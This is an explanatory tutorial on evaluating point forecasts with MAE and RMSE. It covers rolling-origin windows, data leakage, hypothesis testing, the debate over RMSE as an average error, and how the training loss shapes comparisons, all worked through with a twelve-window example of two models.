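# Evaluating point forecasts with MAE and RMSE and comparing two models with one-tailed paired tests across forecast windows

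## Forecasts, errors and forecast windows

Forecast evaluation is the branch of statistics that measures how accurate predictions were and compares forecasting methods. Economists use it for forecasts of inflation and employment, and engineers use it for forecasts of electricity demand or wind speed. Usually, an analyst compares a new model with an established one by running both over the same stretch of history, recording each model's error in each period, and averaging the size of the errors. The two most common averages are the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors with their signs ignored, and the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error.

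Over a short record, one model can have a lower average error by chance, so analysts add a statistical test. The test described here pairs the two models' errors period by period and checks for improvement in one direction only.

### Point forecasts and their errors

A point forecast is a single number predicted for a quantity that will be observed later, such as 3.1 per cent for inflation in June. Forecasters also issue ranges and probability distributions, which need other measures of accuracy. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, define the forecast origin as the last known data point, from which forecasting begins. The horizon, written h, is the number of periods from the origin to the target period. A forecast of June inflation based on data up to March has March as its origin, June as its target period and a horizon of three months.

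The forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast. If the forecast for June inflation is 3.1 per cent and the observed value is 3.4 per cent, the error is 3.4 − 3.1 = +0.3 percentage points. A positive error means that the forecast was too low. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* describes an error as the unpredictable part of an observation rather than a mistake, although a poor forecaster's errors also contain a part that a better forecaster could have predicted.

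Forecast errors are not the same as residuals, which are the differences between a model's fitted values and the data used to fit it. A flexible model can make its residuals almost zero by fitting noise in the sample, but this does not reduce its errors for periods after the forecast origin.

Papers on forecasting use "window" in two senses, often without saying which they mean. A forecast window is one origin together with the target period or periods forecast from it. An estimation window is the stretch of past data used to fit a model before it forecasts. The estimation window ends at or before the origin, and the target periods come after the origin. Some forecasts have no estimation window. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) gives the examples of surveys, market prices and expert judgement, which produce forecasts with no known model. An analyst can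 still compare the errors of these forecasts.

### Moving the origin forward

The simplest method, fixed-origin evaluation, splits the data once, fits the models on the early part and scores them on the rest. Its weakness is that the results depend on a single split date. Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level just after that date can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a single series gives only one error at each horizon, and that the errors may reflect one phase of the year, such as Christmas sales.

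Rolling-origin evaluation uses forecasts made from many dates. After each forecast, the analyst moves the origin forward, adds the newly available data and forecasts again. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) describes it as the most widely accepted and rigorous strategy for testing forecasts over time.

Svetunkov's example has 25 observations and forecasts one, two and three steps ahead. The first origin is period 15, with targets 16, 17 and 18, and the last is period 22, with targets 23, 24 and 25, making eight origins. In general, T observations with a first origin at R give T − R − h + 1 forecasts at horizon h when the origin moves one period at a time; for h = 3 here, 25 − 15 − 3 + 1 = 8. An analyst short of data can instead start at period 17 and let the horizon shrink near the end. This gives eight forecasts one step ahead, seven at two steps and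 six at three, so the averages for different horizons are based on different numbers of errors.

The forecast origin can move forward by more than one period at a time. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, compared 24 forecasting set-ups on smart-meter data from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. The study has 48 origins, seven days apart, each followed by a 30-day forecast window, which gives 48 × 30 × 38 = 54,720 forecasts per set-up. Neighbouring windows share 23 of their 30 target days, so the forecasts provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. In *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026), a study of South African wind stations, the origins are 427 days apart and the windows do not overlap. However, the five windows have ten target days each and cover only 50 of 1,818 days, so one unusual week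 would strongly affect the results.

As the origin moves, the analyst has to decide what happens to the estimation window. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, set out three schemes. With a first origin at period 100, the data used for fitting are these:

| Estimation window | Origin 100 | Origin 101 | Origin 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding (also "recursive") | 1–100 | 1–101 | 1–102 |
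| Rolling | 1–100 | 2–101 | 3–102 |
| Fixed | 1–100 | 1–100 | 1–100 |

An expanding estimation window keeps all past observations, which is useful when the series is short. A rolling window drops old observations, which helps if the process behind the data has changed but makes the estimates less precise if it hasn't. Under the fixed scheme, the analyst estimates the model's coefficients once but still uses new data as inputs to the forecasts. For example, if a model predicts tomorrow's demand as 0.9 times today's, the analyst keeps the 0.9 throughout and updates today's demand at each forecast origin. Tashman, whose review of out-of-sample tests is the source of much of this vocabulary, distinguishes updating a model with new inputs from recalibrating its coefficients.

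One study can use different schemes for different models. Neupane trained the deep neural networks once, before the test period, and gave them the latest 120 days of consumption at each forecast origin. Neupane re-estimated the coefficients of the ARIMA models, standard statistical models that forecast a series from its own past, every 28 days from the most recent 730 days. Comparing the two kinds of model therefore compares whole forecasting routines, including refitting. Users often want that comparison, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the form of the model.

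Choosing the first forecast origin involves a trade-off, which Clark and McCracken (2011) describe in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*. A later origin leaves more data for estimating the coefficients, and so probably gives better forecasts, while an earlier one yields more forecasts and so more information about accuracy. Clark and McCracken found little guidance in the literature on the best split.

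### Using only what was available at the origin

All of this imitates a forecaster who did not know the future, but the imitation fails if information from after the origin enters the forecast. This is called data leakage, and it happens easily. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of an analyst who smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it, so that each early value depends partly on later ones. They also describe a model that forecasts tomorrow's value from summary statistics for the whole of today. It can't be run before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five would only get the forecast on the day it is meant to predict.

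Longer horizons can leak future data into training in a less obvious way. Suppose a model learns from examples that pair the data at one date with the outcome three periods later. At origin 100, the examples dated 98 and 99 have outcomes in periods 101 and 102, which have not happened yet. The remedy in *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on a forecasting application, is to delete the last h − 1 examples before the first origin, which here means two. The application does not do this automatically.

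Choosing a model's settings can also leak information from the test period. This happens when an analyst tries twenty versions of a model on the test period and keeps the best. Neupane tuned on a separate 180-day period that preceded the test period.

Even a careful split by date can give a model later information if statistical agencies have since revised the historical figures. Baker (2026), in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figure for job growth in the year to March 2025 by 898,000. An analyst who downloads today's series and sets the origin at April 2025 is giving the model a correction that nobody had at the time. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, recommends rebuilding the data as they stood at each origin. Revisions also make the "observed value"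 ambiguous, so Ahmed recommends naming the target in advance, either the first published figure or the one in force a set number of days later.

Ahmed raises a further difficulty with foundation models, which are large networks trained on many time series and then applied to new ones without refitting. A model downloaded today may have been trained on data from the target periods, and careful handling of the inputs cannot undo that. Neupane thinks the training data of the models in that study almost certainly did not include Iraqi household meters, which is plausible but hard to check from outside. *Impermanent* (2026), a live benchmark, avoids the problem by collecting every forecast before the outcome exists. Its forecast origins are also one horizon apart, so its forecast windows do not overlap.

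### Why the lower number may be luck

Diebold gives the example of two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Suppose their mean squared errors over the same periods are 1.80 for the survey and 1.92 for the bonds. The survey's error is lower, but even two equally good forecasts would almost never have exactly the same error, so the question is whether the survey is "truly superior or merely lucky".

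The survey's lead could come from a single period. Diebold does not say how many periods there were, but with 100, the squared errors would add up to 180 for the survey and 192 for the bonds, a gap of 12. One period in which the survey missed by 2 points and the bonds by 4 would add 4 to the survey's total and 16 to the bonds' total, which accounts for the entire gap.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the analyst assumes is true unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. In Diebold's example, the null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have equal expected loss. Loss is the penalty for an error, here the squared error, and expected loss is the average loss over infinitely many hypothetical periods like those observed.

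The other ideas are easier to see with a cruder score than squared error. Suppose an analyst counts how many times in 20 periods the survey came closer than the bonds. The null hypothesis is that each was equally likely to come closer in any period, independently of the other periods, so the count behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as favourable to the survey as the one observed. If the survey came closer 15 times, the p-value is the probability of 15 or more heads, which is about 2.1 per cent. This is not the probability that the two forecasts are equally good, which would also depend on how plausible equality was beforehand, and the calculation leaves that out.

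A common convention is to reject the null when the p-value is below 5 per cent. With 20 periods, this means rejecting at a count of 15 or more, since 14 or more heads turn up in 5.8 per cent of runs. The size of a test is how often it rejects when the null is true, which here is 2.1 per cent. Power is how often it rejects when a given real difference exists. If the survey really does come closer in 70 per cent of periods, power is only about 42 per cent, so the test misses this substantial advantage more often than not. If the survey comes closer in 80 per cent of periods, power is about 80 per cent. Power would be higher in both cases with a longer record. Because power can be low, Ahmed warns that failure to reject equal performance does not establish equivalence.

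The 2.1 per cent also depends on the assumption that periods are independent. If the survey's good periods come in runs, long streaks are more common than with a coin, and the test rejects a true null more often than its stated rate. A test is "correctly sized" when its actual rate of false rejections matches the stated one. In *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, Coroneo and Iacone claim that a version of Diebold's test is correctly sized even with only a few forecasts, when the two rates tend to differ.

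### Twelve windows, two models

The running example uses invented numbers small enough to check by hand. Model A is the established model and model B is the new one. Both forecast the same quantity in the same twelve forecast windows, and each window has one target period. The table gives the absolute errors in the units of that quantity.

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
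|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

The figures omit the signs of the errors, so they don't show whether either model tends to forecast too high or too low. The omission doesn't affect the accuracy measures, because absolute and squared errors both ignore the sign.

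Both models forecast the same target period in each window, and a period that was hard to forecast was probably hard for both. Subtracting one loss from the other within each window removes this shared difficulty. The order of subtraction is a convention, but it has to stay the same throughout so that the sign keeps its meaning. The loss difference here is always A's loss minus B's loss. Positive values favour B, the new model, as in window 1, and negative values favour A, the established one, as in window 12.

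## Computing MAE and RMSE and reading them as average deviation

Write e₁, e₂, …, eₙ for a model's errors in n target periods, and |e| for the size of an error without its sign. The two measures are then:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

For the RMSE, the analyst takes the square root only once, after averaging the squared errors over all the windows. This average is the mean squared error (MSE). If the forecasts are in megawatts, the MSE is in megawatts squared and the RMSE is in megawatts.

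For the twelve windows of the running example, the results are these:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | 66 | 54 |
| MAE | 66 / 12 = 5.50 | 54 / 12 = 4.50 |
| Sum of squared errors | 398 | 346 |
| MSE | 398 / 12 = 33.17 | 346 / 12 = 28.83 |
| RMSE | √33.17 = 5.76 | √28.83 = 5.37 |

Model B's MAE is 18 per cent lower than Model A's, but its RMSE is only 7 per cent lower. One reason is B's error of 11 in window 12, which accounts for 20 per cent of its total absolute error (11 of 54) but 35 per cent of its total squared error (121 of 346).

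The MAE is the average distance between forecast and outcome. If every unit of error cost a company £1, model A would cost it £5.50 per window on average and model B £4.50. The RMSE is a quadratic mean, so it can't be read as an average distance. It is the error size that would give the same sum of squared errors if it occurred in every window. Model B's twelve errors range from 1 to 11, and its RMSE is 5.37 because twelve errors of that size would have the same sum of squares.

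### How far apart the two numbers can be

The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE. A conference abstract on ocean forecasting, *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), gives the exact relation:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

The variance here is the average squared distance of the absolute errors from their mean, so it can't be negative. The equation is 33.17 = 30.25 + 2.92 for model A and 28.83 = 20.25 + 8.58 for model B. B's errors vary more in size than A's, which range only from 3 to 8, so B's RMSE is further above its MAE. RMSE and MAE are equal only when all the errors are the same size.

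There is also an upper limit. Squaring the sum of the absolute errors gives every squared error plus a set of products of pairs, none of them negative. The sum of the squared errors is therefore at most (n × MAE)². Dividing by n and taking the root gives RMSE ≤ √n × MAE, and so

1 ≤ RMSE / MAE ≤ √n

The ratio reaches √n, which is 3.46 for twelve windows, only when a model is exactly right in every window except one. If all 54 units of B's error had fallen in a single window, its MAE would still be 4.50, but its RMSE would be 15.59.

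Between these limits, the ratio depends on the shape of the error distribution. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, the ratio is √(π/2), or about 1.253. The Laplace distribution has more errors close to zero and more very large ones. Its MAE equals its scale parameter b and its RMSE equals √2 × b, so the ratio is about 1.414. The ratios in the running example are 1.05 for A and 1.19 for B, but twelve errors are too few to identify a distribution.

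RMSE cannot be lower than MAE for the same set of errors, so comparing the two can reveal mistakes in published figures. *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?* (Chai and Draxler, 2014) tabulates both measures for samples of different sizes, with errors drawn at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For one sample of four errors, the table gives an RMSE of 1.02 and an MAE of 1.16, so it must contain a misprint or figures from two different draws. The figures for the large samples look right, with an RMSE of 1.00 and an MAE of 0.80.

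### Bias and spread

The RMSE also combines two kinds of failure that call for different remedies. The bias is the mean of the errors with their signs kept, so it shows whether a model tends to forecast too low or too high. Write each error as the bias plus a remainder, e = bias + (e − bias). Squaring this gives three terms: bias², the remainder squared, and twice the product of the two. The remainders average zero by construction, so the product term disappears when the analyst averages over all periods. That leaves:

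RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors

This formula uses the variance of the signed errors, whereas the earlier one uses the variance of the absolute errors. The two coincide when all the errors have the same sign, because the bias then equals the MAE in absolute value.

The running example gives the sizes of model A's errors but not their signs. If all twelve forecasts were too low, the bias is 5.50 and the variance is 2.92, and adding 5.50 to every forecast would have cut the RMSE from 5.76 to 1.71. If the forecasts were instead too low in windows 1 to 5 and 10 and too high in the other six, the absolute errors in each group add up to 33. The bias is then zero, the variance is 33.17, and no constant correction would have lowered the RMSE. The MAE is 5.50 and the RMSE is 5.76 in both cases, so it is useful to report the mean error alongside them.

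The RMSE equals the standard deviation of the errors when the bias is zero. Statistical software may still report a slightly different standard deviation, because it usually divides by n − 1 instead of n. For model A with zero bias, dividing by n − 1 gives 6.02 instead of 5.76. Chai and Draxler call the standard deviation of the errors the "standard error", a term that most statisticians reserve for the uncertainty of an estimate such as an average.

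When the bias is large compared with the spread of the errors, both the RMSE and the MAE are close to the size of the bias, as *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* notes. A ratio of RMSE to MAE near 1 can therefore mean that a model makes nearly the same error every time.

### How many errors fall within each number

People often read an average error as the typical error, the one that half of all errors fall below. That number is the median absolute error, and it is usually smaller than either measure. If errors are normal and unbiased, half of them fall within 0.85 times the MAE. About 57.5 per cent fall within the MAE itself and about 68 per cent within the RMSE. The shares are different for other distributions:

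| Errors | RMSE / MAE | Share within the MAE | Share within the RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, unbiased | 1.253 | 57.5% | 68.3% |
| Laplace, unbiased | 1.414 | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| Model A | 1.05 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Model B | 1.19 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Model B's median absolute error is 3.5, a full unit below its MAE. Model A's is 5.5, the same as its MAE.

Central banks have used both measures to show how uncertain their forecasts are. In a note on its staff projections, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2009) set the width of its published ranges at twice the MAE of past projections, after removing unusually large errors. It described this width as consistent with a 57.5 per cent confidence interval, which is the figure for normally distributed errors in the table above. If errors that large can recur, the ranges will contain the outcome less than 57.5 per cent of the time.

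The US Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) uses the RMSE of summer projections for 2006 to 2025 to give a range of plus or minus 1.7 percentage points for economic growth in 2026. If uncertainty is similar to that of the past and the risks on the two sides are balanced, a projection of 3 per cent growth would imply a probability of about 70 per cent that actual growth falls between 1.3 and 4.7 per cent.

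The Federal Reserve's method would give a range 25 per cent wider than one based on the MAE for the same set of normally distributed errors. A reader comparing two banks' ranges without knowing this could mistake a difference in method for a difference in forecasting skill.

The Federal Reserve also describes its ranges as based on the "average size" of past projection errors, which is loose wording for an RMSE. If the growth errors were normal and unbiased, an RMSE of 1.7 would correspond to an average size of about 1.4. EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, a training page for weather forecasters, uses similarly loose wording when it says the RMSE measures "the average magnitude of the error". By contrast, the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the Federal Reserve, uses wording that suits an MAE when it reports that inflation projections for the following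 year were off by about a quarter of a percentage point on average from 2011 to 2019.

### The dispute over RMSE as an average error

Some climate scientists think researchers should stop reporting the RMSE as a measure of average error. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE) over the root mean square error (RMSE)*, call it "an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error". They object that it depends on the number of errors and how much their sizes vary, as well as on their average size.

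Willmott and Matsuura made up several sets of four errors, each with an MAE of 2.0, but the RMSE ranged from 2.0 to 4.0. Those extremes are the limits derived above, with √4 = 2. With an MAE of 2.0, an RMSE of 2.0 requires four errors of size 2, and an RMSE of 4.0 requires three perfect forecasts and one miss of 8. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 would fall in between, with an RMSE of 2.65. Without the MAE, an RMSE of 4.0 for four forecasts could mean that the model missed by 4 every time or by 8 once.

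Willmott and Matsuura restated their case with Robeson in the magazine Eos in 2017, and pointed out that the RMSE can rise while the MAE falls. This would happen in the running example, going from model A to model B, if B had missed by 14 in window 12 instead of 11. B's MAE would be 4.75, still well below A's, but its RMSE would be 5.92, slightly above A's 5.76. The three researchers advise reporting the MAE with the sample size and plotting the errors.

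Chai and Draxler replied that the sets of four errors prove only that the two measures are different, since the MAE can also vary while the RMSE stays constant. For example, errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same RMSE as errors of 4, 0, 0 and 0, but the MAE falls from 2 to 1. Their point is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint about wording, because the average size of the errors halves in this example and only the MAE reflects that.

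They also objected that four errors are too few for either measure. In their simulations with ten normally distributed errors and a true standard deviation of 1, the RMSE ranged from 0.81 to 1.10. For samples this small, they would rather print the errors themselves, which is sensible for the twelve windows here. With 100 errors or more, the RMSE came within 5 per cent of the true value. An analyst can then reconstruct the error distribution from it, because the standard deviation fully describes a normal distribution centred on zero.

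An analyst could do the same with the MAE by multiplying it by 1.253. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* favours the MAE partly because it varies less from sample to sample, but some of that difference arises because the MAE is a smaller number. Once multiplied by 1.253, the MAE has a sampling variance about 14 per cent higher than that of the RMSE in large samples of normal errors. So Chai and Draxler are right that the RMSE is more efficient for normal errors, although the gain is modest.

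Squared errors can lose their advantage over absolute errors when the errors include outliers. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, recounts that Ronald Fisher proved in 1920 that squared errors were the better choice under normality. Fisher nevertheless let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote to the paper. Eddington had found that absolute errors often worked better in practice, because real observations usually contain a few outliers.

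The claim that the RMSE depends on the number of errors is partly right. *Statistical parameters for assessing environmental model performance related to sample size* (2022), a study of satellite measurements of ocean colour, found that the RMSE usually rises more noticeably than the MAE as the sample grows. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected RMSE is 0.80 with one error, 0.94 with four and 0.98 with twelve, and it approaches 1 after that. So although the ratio of the RMSE to the MAE can be as large as √n, it does not generally grow at that rate. The RMSE keeps rising only if a longer record keeps adding larger errors, which the Eos article describes happening when researchers extend a study to a larger area or a longer period.

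Willmott and colleagues argued in 2009 that measures built on sums of squares violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour through a third point. In their example, distances of 4, 2 and 3 satisfy the rule because 4 is less than 2 + 3, but their squares violate it because 16 is more than 4 + 9. Chai and Draxler pointed out that the squared figures correspond to the MSE, and proved that the RMSE satisfies the rule. They are right, but this has little to do with whether readers misunderstand the RMSE.

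Chai and Draxler's weakest claim is that presenting an RMSE assumes unbiased, normal errors. Anyone can compute an RMSE for any set of errors, and the assumption is needed only to infer that about 68 per cent of them lie within one RMSE of zero. Their own example also fails to meet the assumption. They cite an earlier comparison of modelled nitrogen dioxide with satellite data, in which the ratio of RMSE to MAE was between 1.63 and 2.29. Unbiased normal errors would give a ratio of about 1.25, and bias would bring it closer to 1. The errors probably had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, or came from places where the typical size of the error varied widely.

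Hodson calls the choice between MAE and RMSE a false dichotomy. Under the usual assumption of independent errors, the model with the lowest RMSE is the most likely to have produced the data if the errors are normal, and the model with the lowest MAE is the most likely if they are Laplace. Hodson criticises Chai and Draxler for suggesting that analysts might throw out extreme outliers, and adds that the MAE also becomes less reliable as errors depart further from these distributions. Chai and Draxler do not consider the RMSE superior and recommend reporting several measures. Hodson worries that this advice leaves readers to decide which measure matters.

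Willmott and Matsuura have the better argument about wording. The MAE is the average error, so an author who wants to state an average error should report the MAE. The RMSE can still be a good measure, since a user may have good reason to care more about large errors. The Eos article goes too far in concluding from the wording argument that climate models are more accurate than their published RMSEs suggest, because the models look worse than they are only to a reader who mistakes the RMSE for the MAE.

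### Mistaking one deviation for the other

Such mistakes seem to be common even among people who work with these numbers. In finance, "volatility" usually means the standard deviation of returns, the percentage changes in a price. Decision Science News' *We don't quite know what we are talking about when we talk about volatility* (2007) describes a question that Goldstein and Taleb put to 87 finance professionals and students. They asked for the daily and yearly standard deviations of a stock's returns, given that the average return is zero and the stock moves by 1 per cent a day on average, ignoring direction. The respondents were told to assume normally distributed returns and 256 business days in the year.

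The 1 per cent in the question is a mean absolute deviation, so the daily standard deviation is 1.253 times as large, or about 1.25 per cent. If the days are independent, the yearly standard deviation is √256 = 16 times the daily one, or about 20 per cent. Mistaking the 1 per cent for a standard deviation gives 16 per cent, which understates the volatility by a fifth. Reportedly, only three of the 87 people answered correctly.

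The survey is some evidence that people confuse the two deviations, but its question was hard. To answer it, people had to know the factor 1.253 or derive it on the spot, so some who failed may have understood that the two deviations differ. Asking which one is larger would have tested the confusion more directly.

Taleb returned to the subject in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), arguing that people given a standard deviation act as if it were a mean deviation. Taleb blames the name, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1893 for what had been called the "root mean square error". In the essay's example, five daily changes of −23, 7, −3, 20 and −1 have a mean absolute deviation of 10.8, and Taleb gives their root mean square deviation as 15.7. But squaring the changes, averaging the squares and taking the root, as the essay describes, gives 14.1. Dividing the sum of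 squares by four instead of five, as in the usual formula for a sample standard deviation, gives 15.7.

### Wording the result

An analyst could correctly report model B's results in any of these ways:

- "Over the twelve windows, model B's forecasts missed by 4.5 units on average." This is the MAE in plain words.
- "Model B had an RMSE of 5.37 units over twelve windows." The RMSE has no everyday equivalent, so it is best to give it by name, with the number of windows.
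- "If model B's errors are unbiased and roughly normal, and the future resembles these twelve windows, about two-thirds of its errors should be smaller than 5.4 units." The conditions are part of the claim. Twelve windows are too few to check them properly.

The following sentences are wrong, or say more than the numbers support:

- "Model B's forecasts missed by 5.37 units on average." The average miss was 4.50.
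- "Model B's forecasts were 4.5 units too low on average." This turns the MAE into a bias, which nobody can calculate without the signs of the errors.
- "Model B's forecasts came within 4.5 units of the outcome." Five of the twelve did not, and one missed by 11.
- "The standard deviation of model B's errors was 5.37 units." This is true only if the errors averaged zero and the analyst divided by n.
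- "Model B cut the RMSE by 18 per cent." That is the reduction in the MAE. The RMSE fell by 7 per cent.

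## Choosing absolute or squared error before testing

A test of two models compares their average losses, so the analyst has to choose between absolute and squared error before running it. In the running example, model B's lead is larger by MAE than by RMSE, and a slightly bigger miss by model B in window 12 would have put model A ahead on RMSE but not on MAE. The two losses can also give different p-values for the same errors. An analyst who chooses after seeing the results can pick whichever one makes the new model look better.

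### The median and the mean

A forecaster who is unsure about an outcome has a distribution of possible values in mind but must report one number, and the best number depends on the loss function.

Under absolute error, raising the forecast by a small amount reduces the error by that amount if the outcome is higher than the forecast and increases it by that amount if the outcome is lower. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error as long as higher outcomes are more probable than lower ones. The expected error stops falling when the two are equally probable, which happens at the median.

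For squared error, the same algebra that separates bias from variance gives, for any forecast x:

expected squared error = variance of the outcome + (mean − x)²

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the mean is the forecast that minimizes expected squared error. It also minimizes the RMSE, because taking the square root doesn't move the minimum.

The mean and the median coincide if the distribution is symmetric, but they can be far apart if it is skewed. Suppose demand for a spare part is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The median is 0 and the mean is 4. For a forecast x between 0 and 10, the expected absolute error is 0.6x + 0.4(10 − x) = 4 + 0.2x, which is lowest at 0. The expected squared error is 0.6x² + 0.4(10 − x)² = 24 + (x − 4)², which is lowest at 4. Over a long record, three constant forecasts would score as follows:

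| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.75 |

The forecast of 4 is always either 4 too high or 6 too low, but over 100 periods it adds up to 400, the expected total demand. The forecast of 0 is exactly right in about 60 of those periods, but a warehouse that ordered by it would never stock the part. For this reason, Hewamalage and colleagues warn against measures that target the median on series with many zeros. The median can also jump. If the probability of a sale rose from 0.4 to 0.55, the mean would go from 4 to 5.5 and the median from 0 to 10.

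### Telling the forecaster in advance

A forecaster who doesn't know which loss will be used can get a poor score for a good forecast. Gneiting (2009) shows this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* with a simulated asset whose daily value is the square of a normally distributed quantity. The quantity's variance changes daily, and the asset's value averages 1. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows each day's variance and forecasts the mean. Another, the "pessimist", forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97.

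This is because each day's distribution is very skewed, with a median only 0.455 times the mean. The statistician's forecasts are more than twice the best forecasts for absolute error. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median gets an MAE of 0.86, about 10 per cent better than the pessimist's.

Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the loss in advance or name the feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean or the median. If they name a feature, the loss must be "consistent" for it, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting that feature of their own distribution. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Among the losses consistent for the mean, only squared error and its constant multiples depend on the error alone.

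The choice between absolute and squared error seems to depend a lot on custom. In the 2008 volume of the journal *Monthly Weather Review*, Gneiting counted 63 papers that scored point forecasts, 58 of which used squared error. In a 2007 survey of businesses, 9 per cent of respondents used squared error, 36 per cent absolute error and 44 per cent absolute percentage error. This gap is probably too large to be explained by any differences in how errors affect weather services and businesses.

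### The likelihood argument

Hodson reaches the same two losses from another direction, by asking which model is more likely to have produced the data. The argument has five steps:

1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a model given the data is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the data under that model.
2. If nothing favours either model beforehand, the analyst should prefer the one with the higher likelihood.
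3. Suppose the errors are independent and come from one normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The likelihood is then the product of the n normal densities, each equal to exp(−e²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).
4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: log L = −n log σ − (n/2) log(2π) − (sum of e²) / 2σ².
5. For a given σ, only the last term depends on the forecasts. The model with the smallest sum of squared errors, and therefore the lowest RMSE, has the highest likelihood.

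For Laplace errors, the density is exp(−|e|/b) / (2b), and the same steps give log L = −n log(2b) − (sum of |e|) / b. The model with the highest likelihood is therefore the one with the lowest MAE.

In the running example, both measures favour model B, but the strength of the evidence depends on the assumed error distribution. If each model has the spread that best fits its own errors, the likelihood of n outcomes is proportional to 1/MSE^(n/2) for normal errors and 1/MAE^n for Laplace errors. The twelve outcomes are therefore (33.17/28.83)⁶ ≈ 2.3 times as probable under model B as under model A if errors are normal, and (5.50/4.50)¹² ≈ 11 times as probable if they are Laplace.

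Hodson suggests weighting the two measures by how well each error distribution fits. A's errors are about 15 times as likely under the normal distribution as under the Laplace, and B's are about three times as likely. That favours the RMSE, but only weakly, because the comparison uses twelve errors and assumes they are independent.

The likelihood argument leaves out the consequences of errors and which forecast the user wanted. The normal and Laplace distributions are both symmetric, so each has a mean equal to its median, and the conflict in the spare-part example can't arise. A warehouse that needs expected demand should score forecasts by squared error even if the errors look more Laplace than normal.

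Hodson recommends taking logarithms of quantities such as river flow to make the errors closer to normal, but this can change the forecast's target. On the log scale, forecasting the mean of the logarithm gives the lowest RMSE. Converted back to the original units, that forecast is lower than the mean flow, and it equals the median flow if flows are lognormal.

Hodson cites an exchange between Fisher and Eddington that was about measuring the spread of observations. In *Stellar Movements* (1914), Eddington advised astronomers to use the mean absolute deviation instead of the root mean square, contrary to most textbooks. In reply, Fisher's *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation* (1920) gave the proof for normal data, to which Eddington added the footnote about outliers.

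The statistician John Tukey returned to the question in 1960 by mixing normal data with a few observations drawn from a distribution with three times the standard deviation. According to Hampel's survey *Robust Estimation*, the absolute measure becomes more precise once these observations make up 0.18 per cent of the data, or about one in 550. Fisher's theorem was correct, but it is a poor guide to data with even a few outliers. Neither Fisher nor Eddington was comparing forecasts, so their dispute is about how much each average varies from sample to sample and doesn't settle which forecast to request.

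### Training on one loss and judging by another

Developers fit most forecasting models by minimising a loss on past data, and that loss determines whether the model predicts a mean or a median, even if nobody explicitly chose either. Hewamalage and colleagues report regularly seeing papers in leading AI journals and conferences that compare models by MAE after training only the proposed model on absolute error and all its competitors on squared error.

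Suppose a developer trains two identical networks on the demand data from the spare-part example, one on absolute error and the other on squared error. With enough data, the first learns to forecast 0 and the second learns to forecast 4. The first has a 17 per cent lower MAE, and the second has a 23 per cent lower RMSE. Given enough forecast windows, a one-tailed test could favour either network, depending on which metric it uses. Either result would be correct about the forecasts, but the difference would come from the training loss, since the networks have the same design and the same information.

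The effect is smaller when the skew is less extreme. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, simulated 10,000 outcomes of a skewed weather variable and derived several forecasts from the same information. The mean forecast had a lower RMSE than the median forecast (7.58 against 7.75) but a higher MAE (5.09 against 5.00). Both differences are only about 2 per cent, but differences of that size could easily be significant in a test on 10,000 forecasts.

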